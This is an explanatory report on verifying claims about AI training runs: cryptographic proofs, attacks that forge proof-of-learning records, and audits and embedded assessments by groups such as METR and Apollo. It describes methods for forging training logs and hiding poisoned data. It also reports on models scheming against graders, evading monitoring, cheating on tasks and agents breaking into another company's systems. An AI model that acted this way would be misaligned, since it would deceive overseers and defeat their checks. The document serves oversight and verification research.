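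Another problem is that the proposed pilot accepts only claims that a verifier can test on a prepared set of examples, and nobody can prepare examples of an objective they haven't thought of. The pilot could therefore provide better evidence about refusals, which ordinary tests already measure fairly well, and still not show that a model has no hidden objective. It would also be difficult to run on the largest models. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that a full analysis of models with more than 405 billion isn't yet feasible on secure computers.

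They say they would substantially revise their view if, within two or three years, testers routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the models. A 58% success rate on behaviours that researchers planted is well short of that. If the pilot fails, they want governments to ask developers for narrower claims. Governments could reasonably do this now, since a developer can already support the claim "we looked for these 14 behaviours and did not find them" but not the claim "the model has no hidden objective".

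## Technical proofs of what happened in a training run

A developer can most simply prove what it trained a model on by publishing the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints. A few developers do this. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published the exact order in which it fed the training data to its Pythia models. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 2 openly enough for Banaei and colleagues to repeat a stage of its training with some documents swapped.

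A novelist can search such a model's training data for sentences from her book, and a benchmark's creator can search it for test questions. Anyone with enough computing power can also load a checkpoint, train it on the data the developer says came next, and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

It is harder to confirm that the published files are complete. A dishonest developer could train on a library of pirated books and delete them from the public copy. Searching that copy wouldn't reveal the books, and repeating the run to expose the deletion would cost about as much as the original. Outsiders also can't tell from a file alone whether the developer had permission to use it.

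Most developers of commercial models don't publish their training data, so researchers have looked for ways to prove facts about a training run while revealing less.

### Hashes and commitments

Most of these methods rely on cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and the same file always gives the same string. Changing one comma gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same string.

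A developer can publish the hash of its dataset before training and keep the data private. Cryptographers call this a commitment. If the developer later shows the data to a checker, the checker can hash it and see whether it has changed.

The developer can also use a Merkle tree to prove that a single document is in the dataset without showing the rest. It hashes every document, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and continues until only one hash is left, which it publishes. For a billion documents, the developer needs to reveal only the document and about 30 hashes, because halving a billion 30 times leaves about one.

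A commitment fixes the data but does not show that the developer trained on it. A company could commit to a copy of Wikipedia and then train on something else. The checker also needs evidence that the developer used the committed data to train the model.

### Proof of learning and the attacks on it

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed recording the training run so that others could repeat parts of it. They wanted to help the owners of stolen models prove that they had trained them, and to let people who outsource training check the work. The trainer saves a checkpoint every k steps, together with the settings and the order and hashes of the data. The checker picks two neighbouring checkpoints, W_t and W_{t+k}, repeats the k steps between them to get her own version, W′_{t+k}, and accepts the record if:

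distance between W′_{t+k} and W_{t+k} < δ

The checker needs the tolerance δ because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ a little from a + (b + c), and chips don't always add in the same order. Repeating every step would take as much computation as training, so the checker repeats only the steps that changed the weights most, because Jia and colleagues expected a fake record to contain large jumps.

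They also argued that faking a record would take at least as much computation as training the model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues disputed this in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021). Their attacks adjust training examples until a training step on them leads to a checkpoint the attacker has chosen. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues could not get one of these attacks to work, and found that another succeeded only if the attacker could choose how often to save checkpoints. But they also found simpler attacks that did work.

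One attack exploits the tolerance, which is how far a checker's result may be from the saved checkpoint. Suppose the finished weights are 100 units away from the random starting weights, and the tolerance is 1 unit. The attacker draws a straight line between the two sets of weights and saves 200 fake checkpoints along it, half a unit apart. He then claims that the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, was almost zero. A checker who repeats a step ends up almost where she started, about half a unit from the next checkpoint, so she accepts the step. The attacker can claim to have used any data, because at that learning rate the data has almost no effect on the weights.

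This fake passed even when Fang and colleagues checked every step. In another of their attacks, the attacker fakes all the steps except a few genuine ones, which are large enough to attract all the checks.

A developer could forge a training log to deny that it trained on a particular record. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a model's owner could replace the batches containing that record with other data and present the altered log as evidence. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) had already made the more general point that two datasets with nothing in common can lead to nearly identical weights. A developer therefore cannot prove from the weights alone that it removed someone's data.

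How serious this is depends on how closely a forger can imitate honest training. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) found that existing forgeries often left errors several orders of magnitude larger than the differences between honest repetitions of the same training. A checker who sets the tolerance just above this normal variation would catch those forgeries. The researchers suspect that finding a perfect forgery made of valid data is computationally infeasible even for some very simple models, but they have not proved it.

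Fang and colleagues also stopped all the attacks known in 2022 by scaling the tolerance to the size of each step. In the straight-line example, the repeated step barely moves the weights, so the tolerance would be almost zero and the fake would fail. They could not show that this would stop future attacks.

### Proof of training data

Proof of learning was designed only to make forgery more expensive than honest training, but a company that wants to hide its use of pirated books might willingly pay more. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) therefore set a stricter goal, called proof of training data, which should withstand any computationally feasible attack. In their method, the trainer gives the data, code and checkpoints in confidence to a trusted checker.

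The trainer first hashes every document, combines the hashes with a short random number it chooses, and hashes the result. This gives a seed, a number that a public program uses to generate the random starting weights and the order of the data. The checker can recalculate the seed and confirm that the trainer used it.

The seed makes it much harder to design data that produces a particular model. An attacker who wants a document to push the weights in a certain direction has to know what the weights will be when training reaches that document. But if he edits even one letter of the data, the seed changes, and so do the starting weights and the order of the documents. He also can't choose starting weights that are close to the model he wants.

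The checker then looks for signs that the model really did train on the stated data at the stated time. For a document d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define memorisation as:

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d

Choi and colleagues used the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, to track memorisation during training. They found that memorisation of a document jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on it and then slowly fades. If the trainer says that the model trained on a batch between the fifth and sixth checkpoints, the jump should appear at the sixth. They saw this pattern in their own 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and in EleutherAI's Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. The Pythia result is also some independent evidence that EleutherAI stated its data order correctly.

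The test exposed fake checkpoints made by interpolating between real ones, because the fakes had not memorised the right documents. It could also estimate how much of the stated data the trainer had secretly skipped. The new tests need about 1% of the training documents and add about 1.3% to the run's computation, not counting any segments the checker retrains.

The method is much worse at detecting data the trainer adds secretly, because the checker can't test whether the model memorised documents she doesn't know about. Choi and colleagues simulated this by enlarging one segment by 50% with web text or by 5% with computer code. Both additions caused a suspicious jump in the weights, and retraining the segment confirmed the suspicion. A modest addition to a few segments would escape detection. Choi and colleagues say the method cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, and as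 few as 250 documents were enough for the backdoor Souly and colleagues tested.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A trainer that uses the Choi method has to show its private information to somebody. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting the trainer convince a checker that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private numbers that went into it.

The prover writes the calculation as a large set of equations and commits to every intermediate value. The checker then tests the equations at random points. This works because two different polynomials of degree 1,000 agree at no more than 1,000 points. If a false calculation gives the wrong polynomial, and the checker picks a point at random from a billion billion possibilities, she has at most a one in 10¹⁵ chance of missing the error. She doesn't need to repeat the calculation, and the prover can hide the private values with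 additional randomness.

*zkDL* (2023) introduced what it described as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presented a proof that hides the training examples but fails if the trainer uses an example its declared policy does not allow, changes the settings, or skips or reorders an update. This comes close to proving the process claim "we fine-tuned only on approved data". But according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), proofs of training usually reveal the training procedure even when they hide the data, and many companies consider the procedure a trade secret.

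Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing one takes much longer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports on a fine-tuning method that changes only a small set of added weights. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving a single step takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a three-month run would take about 250 years on the same hardware. A company could spread the work over more chips, but it would still have to pay for all the computing.

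Current provers also work with whole numbers, while the chips that train models use rounded decimals. Developers therefore have to prove a computation that closely approximates what the chips did. The approximation may be good enough for checking one answer, but small differences can build up over a million training steps.

Researchers have tried to reduce the computation by proving less. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer first commits to the finished weights. An auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves what score the committed model gets on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations on 512 tokens took 131 seconds. Because the trainer cannot change the weights after learning which texts the auditor picked, this is a good way to support an outcome claim such as a test score. Although "PoT" stands for "proof of training",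 the method does not establish what data the trainer used.

Another option is to prove only a random sample of steps. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) describes a way to do this for the largest models. The trainer commits to the data, the starting weights and the model's structure before the run, and hashes intermediate results during it. An auditor then demands proofs for randomly chosen steps, so the trainer can't predict which ones will be checked. The proofs would cover the exact arithmetic of the chips and keep the model's structure private.

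Devices on the network cables would also record hashes of the traffic between machines, because otherwise the trainer could invent consistent records for a run that never took place. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the non-profit research institute MIRI, likewise combines network taps with random checks of records that the trainer has already committed to.

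Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their system would add roughly 2–10% to the cost of training and that a working prototype would take about 36 months. Nobody has built it, and the design does not cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token, as many of the largest do. They make a good case that the cost of such proofs could fall enormously, but developers can't base any assurance on the system today.

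### Hardware that attests which program ran

Some chips can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The chip hashes the program before it starts and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in, producing a signed statement called an attestation. A checker who has read the program can compare its hash with the signed one to confirm that the chip ran that exact program.

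For a training run, the program would hash the data, train the model on it, hash the finished weights and include both hashes in the signed report. The checker would then know which data went in and which model came out without seeing either. This is far faster than a zero-knowledge proof because the chip does the ordinary calculation only once. Both sides first have to agree on the code. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic of how the two sides could inspect such code together.

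Xia and colleagues point out that the checker has to trust the manufacturer. The checker also has to trust that the protected area has no flaws, because an attacker who extracts a chip's key could sign reports about runs that never happened. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that only a few companies make suitable chips, so a government may not want to rely on a rival country's suppliers. They estimate that chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install.

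An attestation can also be accurate when the code contains mistakes. When Anthropic trained a model to imitate bad behaviour that it should only have learned to report, the fault was in how the training program weighted the text. A chip would have correctly attested that program, but someone would still have had to find the bug.

### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) presents the most practical system so far. It uses lightweight fingerprints for every step and compute-intensive checks for a few. A small program on the trainer's machine records the run as it happens and produces a certificate, or "witness", that outsiders can check later.

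The certificate is a chain of signed records. The first record contains hashes of the starting weights and of the function that performs each update. Each later record covers one update and contains a hash of the data and fingerprints of the model before and after. It also includes a hash of the previous record, so a trainer who alters an old record breaks every link that follows. The "after" fingerprint of one update must match the "before" fingerprint of the next, which makes it hard to insert an unrecorded update between them.

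Hashing billions of weights after every update would be too slow. The program therefore multiplies each matrix of weights by a much narrower, fixed matrix Q and hashes the smaller result. A change Δ escapes this fingerprint only if:

Δ × Q = 0

In a toy case with two weights and Q = (0.6, 0.8), changing only one weight always changes the fingerprint. To hide a change, a trainer has to alter both weights in the right proportion, for example by adding 4 to the first and subtracting 3 from the second, because 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. In general, if Q has l columns, any hidden change to a row of weights has to alter at least l + 1 weights in that row.

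The fingerprints show that the records fit together, but not that the trainer calculated each update correctly from the stated data. To test that, the program repeats some updates. It records each update's result first, then uses a random number that the trainer can't predict to decide whether to repeat that update. The system counts an abandoned run as a failure, so the trainer can't keep restarting until the checks happen to miss the false updates.

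As with random checks of what graders received, the chance of catching at least one of k false updates is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the share of updates that the program repeats. If p is 1% and the program always recognises a false update when it repeats it, this gives:

| False updates | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

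Replaying 1% of updates is very effective against large-scale cheating but weak against a single falsified update. A trainer who secretly adds 250 poisoned documents to 250 different updates has about a 92% chance of being caught. If the trainer can fit them all into one update and the poison still works, that chance falls to 1%. Liu and Sharma spread their simulated attacks evenly over the run, so they did not test this case. A checker could require more replays or also look for unusually large weight changes in single updates, as Choi and colleagues do.

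The formal guarantee is weaker than what the table shows. When the program repeats an update, it compares the fingerprint, the optimiser's state (the running averages that training uses to set each step) and one randomly chosen weight. Suppose a trainer finds a false change that affects only 1% of the weights and leaves the fingerprint and the optimiser's state the same. Each replay then has a 1% chance of checking an altered weight, and a trainer who makes 300 such updates has only about a 3% chance of being caught.

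Liu and Sharma tried to make changes of this kind in a 100-million-parameter model, but could not make a useful one that evaded the fingerprint without damaging the model. This result is encouraging, but proof of learning also passed its designers' own tests before other researchers broke it.

Outsiders can use the certificate to ask whether a particular text was in the data. For every stretch of L tokens, the program records a short hash of the form:

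H = (d₁ × aᴸ⁻¹ + d₂ × aᴸ⁻² + … + d_L) mod p

Here d₁ to d_L are the numbers that stand for the tokens, a is a fixed number and p is a large prime. A novelist can calculate the same hashes for her book and look for matches. A match is evidence that the passage was in the data (inclusion). If there is no match, no declared batch contained a stretch of L tokens from her book (exclusion). Exclusion is especially valuable because outsiders cannot establish it from the model itself. An honest developer would word it as "no passage of at least L tokens from this book appears in our declared data", since a translation would have different hashes.

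Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to about 2 billion parameters. At 1% replay, it detected substituted, added and removed data about as often as their theory predicted. For the 2-billion-parameter model, trained on two chips, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. A checker can verify the certificate on a single core of an ordinary processor.

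These results are impressive, and the cost is reasonable for a university or a small company. But taking 19% longer could add up to $19 million to the cost of a $100 million run, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think large developers would accept only a single-digit percentage overhead. Nobody knows yet how the overhead would change on tens of thousands of chips.

The system also depends heavily on the recording program, which runs on a machine that the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma protect the program by obfuscating its code, and they assume that the trainer can't copy it, change it or imitate its signatures. A large company with skilled engineers and a strong motive might do so, and could then sign a false certificate. Their mathematical proof assumes stronger protection than they used in practice. Running the recorder on secure hardware, or proving its work in zero knowledge, would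 be safer, but either would bring back some of that method's problems.

### What a dishonest trainer could still hide

Even a perfect proof covers only the bytes that the trainer declares. If those bytes are another model's paraphrase of a textbook, every hash will be correct, but the proof won't show that a model wrote the text. To close this gap, the trainer would have to identify that model and provide a similar proof for it, and someone would still have to read samples of the data.

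He could also hide data inside the training program, for example as a long table of numbers that he describes as a setting. Liu and Sharma limit the program's size because a program with a whole library inside it would not need any declared data. A small table might still fit, so a person should read the code as well.

A proof doesn't establish where a file came from or whether the trainer had a licence. A company could scrape photographs from the web, label them "licensed" and commit to the labels. Photographers and agencies could prevent this by signing each file when they license it, so a checker can verify their signatures. But a signature shows only who signed. The contributors who sold AI-generated images through Adobe Stock could have signed those too, and the signatures wouldn't have shown customers that Firefly was trained partly on AI-generated images.

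A trainer can cheat even more easily through the starting weights. They can train a model on pirated books, call the result the "starting weights", and then produce a valid proof of a second run on licensed text. Liu and Sharma make no claim about what the starting weights contain, because they want their system to work for fine-tuning. If the trainer claims to have started from scratch, the checker can require random weights generated from a public seed, as in the Choi method. If training began from an existing model, the checker also needs a proof for that model and for any model before it.

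Reinforcement learning runs are harder to verify because the model writes its own training data as it trains. Choi and colleagues' method calculates a seed from the training data before the run, which is impossible when the model hasn't written its answers yet. A dishonest trainer could declare a harmless set of tasks and a grader, then secretly reward answers with a different grader that favours the company's products. The certificate could record the answers and rewards accurately without showing which grader produced the rewards.

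To prevent this, the trainer could commit to the tasks, graders and random seeds beforehand, log every answer as the model writes it, and let the checker rerun the grading of randomly chosen episodes. This could provide good evidence that no reward depended on the model's reasoning, since the log would show exactly what each grader received. It would work less well when people give the scores or the model uses live websites, because the checker can't rerun a person's judgement and the web pages may have changed. In those cases, the trainer would need signed records from the raters and saved copies of the pages.

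Finally, a company could prove how it trained one model and then sell access to another. If it publishes the weights, anyone can hash them and compare the hash with the one in the proof. Most users of commercial chatbots never get the weights, so they need evidence about each answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives this as a reason to develop proofs that an answer came from a certified model and that take less computation to produce. According to the paper, producing such a proof usually takes at least 1,000 times as much computation as the original calculation.

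The overhead of producing proofs is falling quickly for some models. Xia and colleagues list a system from the company Attestable that produces 53 tokens per second, with proofs, from a 31-billion-parameter model on a single chip. This is fast enough for a chat. But a company would also have to prove every later change to the model, including compressing the weights to make it cheaper to run. A compressed model has a different hash, so the company would have to prove that it made the new file from the old one and added nothing else.

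## Auditors with access to the company's records

A technical proof can't show whether a developer had permission to use a file, and someone still has to read the training code. An auditor inside the company can read the licence and the code, and question the people responsible for them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for such audits.

They define verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training, and evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. For example, searching the list of training files for a certain archive is verification, while measuring how much of the archive a filter would miss is evaluation. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines a company's activities, records, technology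 and claims to assure others that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. Audits of leading AI developers would include both verification and evaluation, with deep and secure access to non-public information.

Some companies also have internal audit teams that are partly independent of the product teams. Brundage and colleagues don't consider these auditors independent enough to provide credible assurance, but internal checks can be very good at finding mistakes. OpenAI used its own detector to find that graders had seen the reasoning of several models, and Anthropic's staff discovered that a safety dataset was missing. An internal audit can therefore give a developer adequate grounds for a claim, even though users must still trust the company's account.

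### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on the company's statements. At the highest, she assumes that the company may be trying to deceive her. The last two columns of this table apply the access at each level to two typical claims:

| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | "We left this archive out" | "We trained the model to refuse" |
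|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of the model, its chain of thought, some documents, written statements about training | She can say whether the claim fits the documents | She can test refusals but takes the training on trust |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs, records of decisions and computing use, interviews with staff | She can check whether staff followed the exclusion policy in the cases she samples | She can repeat some of the company's tests and ask staff how they trained the model |
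| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and their weights, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | She can trace the data through the run and would probably notice a major secret run | She can examine the examples and the graders |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Training data, tamper-evident logs, checks of the hardware, unannounced inspections | She can confirm it even if the company tries to cheat, unless it uses an unknown method | The same |

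Loose estimates suggest that an AAL-1 audit would add at most 0.6% to the cost of a $100 million training run, and an AAL-2 audit about 1% or more. These figures are much lower than the overhead of up to 19% that *Training Witnesses* measured on small models, but the audits also prove much less about the data.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They recommended it as a minimum for all leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments and would benefit from greater demand for them. Their low rating of current practice is more credible because it covers their own work.

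The levels rank audits by how much deception they can rule out, but some claims are easy to check at any level if the company is honest. The paper lists inspection of training data only under AAL-4, although an AAL-3 auditor, who has the authority to examine anything, could presumably inspect it too. Yet even an auditor on a two-week visit could search one run's file list for an archive, if the company let her see the list. She could have noticed Anthropic's missing safety dataset in the same way. She would not catch a company that had prepared a false list. Developers whose users mainly worry about honest mistakes could therefore get a useful check fairly cheaply by opening a few well-chosen records to a low-level audit.

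Auditors can also reach a correct conclusion about one part of a company and wrongly apply it to the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, while Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off for contractors, an auditor who tested only its public products could have correctly reported that those products had the classifiers, but would have missed that the contractors' access did not. Conclusions also go out of date, so a developer should stop citing an audit report once the versions or settings it covers have changed in ways that matter.

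### Examining the training run

Most outside testers see a model only when training is nearly over. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise much earlier, while the company uses the model internally, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

Apollo has proposed that outsiders also carry out training-run assessments, which examine how a model changed during post-training and what the developer did about it. The main purpose is to detect scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. A scheming model can pass the final tests only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning doesn't reveal the scheming. Earlier in training, it may be worse at both. For example, a model that is starting to learn to please its graders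 for its own ends might write the plan in its chain of thought, and later do the same thing without writing it down.

The proposal estimates a somewhat better than even chance that scheming would be detectable at some point during training but much harder to detect at the end. This is a guess, because nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge in ordinary training. But the assessments would also help with the more mundane question of whether a developer's claims about training are true.

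The simplest kind of assessment tests intermediate checkpoints. The outsider can send the developer a fixed set of tests to run, or question the checkpoints directly. Direct questioning is better because a strange answer often suggests the next question. Neither method requires access to the training data, but the outsider does need to read the model's raw reasoning. A competitor that got enough of that reasoning could use it to train an imitation.

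In a data inspection, auditors examine the example conversations, the reinforcement-learning environments and their graders, and the model's scored attempts. A checkpoint test may show that a model would deceive its graders, but only the training record can show that it did so during training and got a high score for it. The record can also help auditors find the cause. It is fairly easy to replace a single faulty dataset, but not to remove a slight pressure spread across hundreds of environments. Apollo worries that developers have an incentive to settle for the explanation that a single dataset was at fault.

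Data inspections are the most useful of these assessments for checking claims about training. An auditor could compare the planned datasets with the ones used in the run, or read what the graders received. These checks alone would have missed the bug that made Claude Fable 5 learn the bad behaviour it was supposed to report. To find it, the auditor would also have needed to check how the training program weighted each part of the conversation.

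In a process review, the developer shares a record of its decisions during the run, including what staff noticed and how they responded. Staff might have returned to an earlier checkpoint, repaired a grader or added new examples. Each response can be sensible on its own and still contribute to a problem. Suppose staff see alarming reasoning, add examples of nicer reasoning, and do this 20 times. The developer could still truthfully say that no reward depended on the model's reasoning, but it would have repeatedly selected for reasoning that does not alarm its staff. An auditor could see this in a log of those decisions, although researchers don't yet know how much of this selection is too much.

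The largest obstacle is secrecy. Training data is mostly valuable in bulk, so developers can protect it by keeping it on their own machines and limiting how much an auditor takes away. But a clever training method may fit in one sentence, which an auditor can remember after reading it. Companies can do little about this except ask auditors to sign a confidentiality agreement. Apollo expects process reviews to be easier to arrange than data inspections, because the developer can redact the log.

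Developers could also start with an old training run, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. Alternatively, the auditor could write instructions for a grading model, which the developer would run on its data before returning the scores. This protects the data well, but the auditor has to trust the developer to run her instructions on all of it.

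Assessing a training run need not delay a release, because outsiders can do much of the work while training continues. But auditors need access to develop good methods, and companies are reluctant to grant it until those methods are proven. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), announced on 16 November, is one attempt to solve this problem. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, and one of their four questions is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert oversight.

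### Assessors who work inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside assessors work in a developer's offices with the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. Government inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. The assessors could ask for any relevant information, and the company would have to explain any refusal. They would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. A senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body.

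This would be much closer to AAL-3 than to AAL-1, but with a narrower scope. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to begin with how the company's own AI agents are monitored and restricted, and whether models remain aligned throughout their development. They do not prioritize claims about excluded data. Embedded assessors would be well placed to check such claims, but only if the agreement covered them.

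The first two embedded assessments were far smaller than the proposal. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the three investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable.

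An auditor sometimes needs more of another resource, such as queries, rather than more access. Goyal and colleagues varied how much of a model's internal activity the auditor could see, how many queries she could make, and the size of the neural network she trained to do the audit. For each combination, they recorded the best result any of their designs achieved, then looked for different combinations with equal results. For example, if 200 queries with internal access do as well as 2,000 without it, a company could offer the extra queries and keep the internals private.

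They tried this on three tasks. The first was to estimate how differently small classifiers treated two groups of people, and more queries and a larger network helped more than internal access. The second was to detect whether a developer had reported a classifier's real response to a query or its response to a different input, and internal access was decisive. The third was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to one hidden layer, an intermediate stage of the model's calculation, was crucial, but access to more layers was not. On new kinds of lies, extra access did not always help, but a larger network did.

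This helps with outcome claims, because an auditor and a company that disagree about access can bargain over queries and computing power instead. It helps much less with process claims. No number of queries can replace a list of training files, since a model may have trained on a novel and be unable to reproduce it. Goyal and colleagues did not test access to documents or logs, although they say their method could include it.

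A developer could give a few embedded assessors a lot of access, or use many outside auditors who have less access but more independence. To support a claim that certain data was excluded, it could use both. It could publish a hash of every training document, and an embedded auditor could confirm that the hashes match the files used in the training run. Authors could then search the published list for exact copies of their work without anyone revealing the data.

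### What METR tested and what it took on trust

METR's assessments show how far current practice is from these plans. When it tested GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading. This table separates what METR tested in three assessments from what it mostly learned from the companies:

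| Assessment | What METR tested | What it mostly relied on companies for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | The model's abilities, and its reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance | Answers to the assurance checklist |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March 2026 | The abilities of their most capable internal models | How they used and monitored AI internally, and how fast they were progressing |
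| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Its performance and cheating on software tasks | Answers to a questionnaire, other benchmark scores and reports of internal incidents |

In the four-company assessment, METR could also draw on its own test of Anthropic's monitoring, so it did not take everything in the last column on trust.

A company's answer is more reliable if the company looked carefully for errors. Suppose that 10 of 100 training runs contain an unnoticed error. A company that has not looked will say "no error" about all 100 and be wrong about 10. If it has a check that finds nine of the ten errors, and it admits what it finds, it will say "no error" about 91 runs and be wrong about one, so the chance that this answer is false falls from 10% to about 1%. An auditor who can't inspect the training run should therefore at least ask how the company checked and how many planted errors its check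 would find.

The GPT-5.6 Sol assessment shows how indirect the evidence can be. METR was reassured that the model misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI had noticed and reported it, and took this as a good sign about several of OpenAI's practices, including not training against the chain of thought. This is reasonable, because a model trained to hide its intentions would probably have been harder to catch. But METR's list of what OpenAI supplied includes two versions of the model, its raw reasoning, a setup guide and the questionnaire answers, but no training records. OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning in other models shows that a company can sincerely report that it doesn't train against the chain of thought and be wrong. METR says that an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring.

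METR also reviews risk reports that Anthropic writes about itself. In its October 2025 review, METR had to assume that Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and it warned that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes four more such reviews in 2026, most of which covered one section of a report. For Anthropic's February 2026 report, the list shows a review of the section on automated research. Anthropic later raised that report's rating for biological-weapons risk, which that section did not cover, because of the contractor chats. It would have been misleading to reassure someone about biological weapons by saying "METR reviewed our risk report," although METR did review part of it.

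In its most extensive assessment of one company so far, METR examined how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff spent more than eleven weeks inside the company. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. The assessment resembles an AAL-2 audit in length and access, but it covered only one subject.

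None of this work would let a developer say that METR had confirmed its data exclusions. OpenAI could truthfully say something like this about GPT-5.6 Sol: "METR tested the model's abilities and read its reasoning. We also answered questions about our practices. METR did not inspect our training data or independently check what our graders received."

### Who decides what the public reads

An auditor may see everything relevant and still be unable to publish it. For the GPT-5.6 Sol assessment, METR signed a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's legal and communications staff to approve its text. They informally agreed that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers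 not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

In its defence, METR argues that companies need to be able to share technical details without making them public, and that they can reasonably check a report for trade secrets. It also argues that evaluators can try out new kinds of assessment more easily before these become a formal oversight system. Both arguments seem right for an experiment. They are a weaker defence if a company later cites the experiment to users as proof that outsiders are monitoring it, which is presumably why METR added its warning.

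The terms were better in the four-company assessment. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies could not veto the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after reading their comments. But each company decided which of its non-public information METR could include. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

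A company could also withdraw without METR telling the public, provided it had not yet approved any such information. Suppose five companies join an assessment and the one with the worst results leaves. Readers would see a report on four companies and have no reason to suspect there had been a fifth. METR offered this option so that companies would take part, and the pilot might have been impossible without it. In future assessments, METR could publish the participants' names at the start.

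METR is unusually open about how its need for good relations with companies affected its work. It designed parts of the process around that need and objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions and considers the pilot an excellent step forward. Its account suggests that the report's claims are more reliable than any conclusions readers might draw from its omissions.

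This dependence comes mainly from the need for access rather than from money. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. METR is funded by donations, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. It could therefore survive losing any particular company's goodwill, but it would no longer be able to assess that company's internal systems.

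An auditor paid by the company it audits may not be fully independent. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI firm owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work, though it acknowledged in the announcement that such an arrangement should not work this way. Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on the result, but that this is not enough because an auditor may still hope for more work. In other industries, rules often treat a client that supplies 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. There are so few leading AI developers that one could easily supply a larger share of a specialised firm's fees. The paper also recommends waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and calls for alternatives to payment by the audited company.

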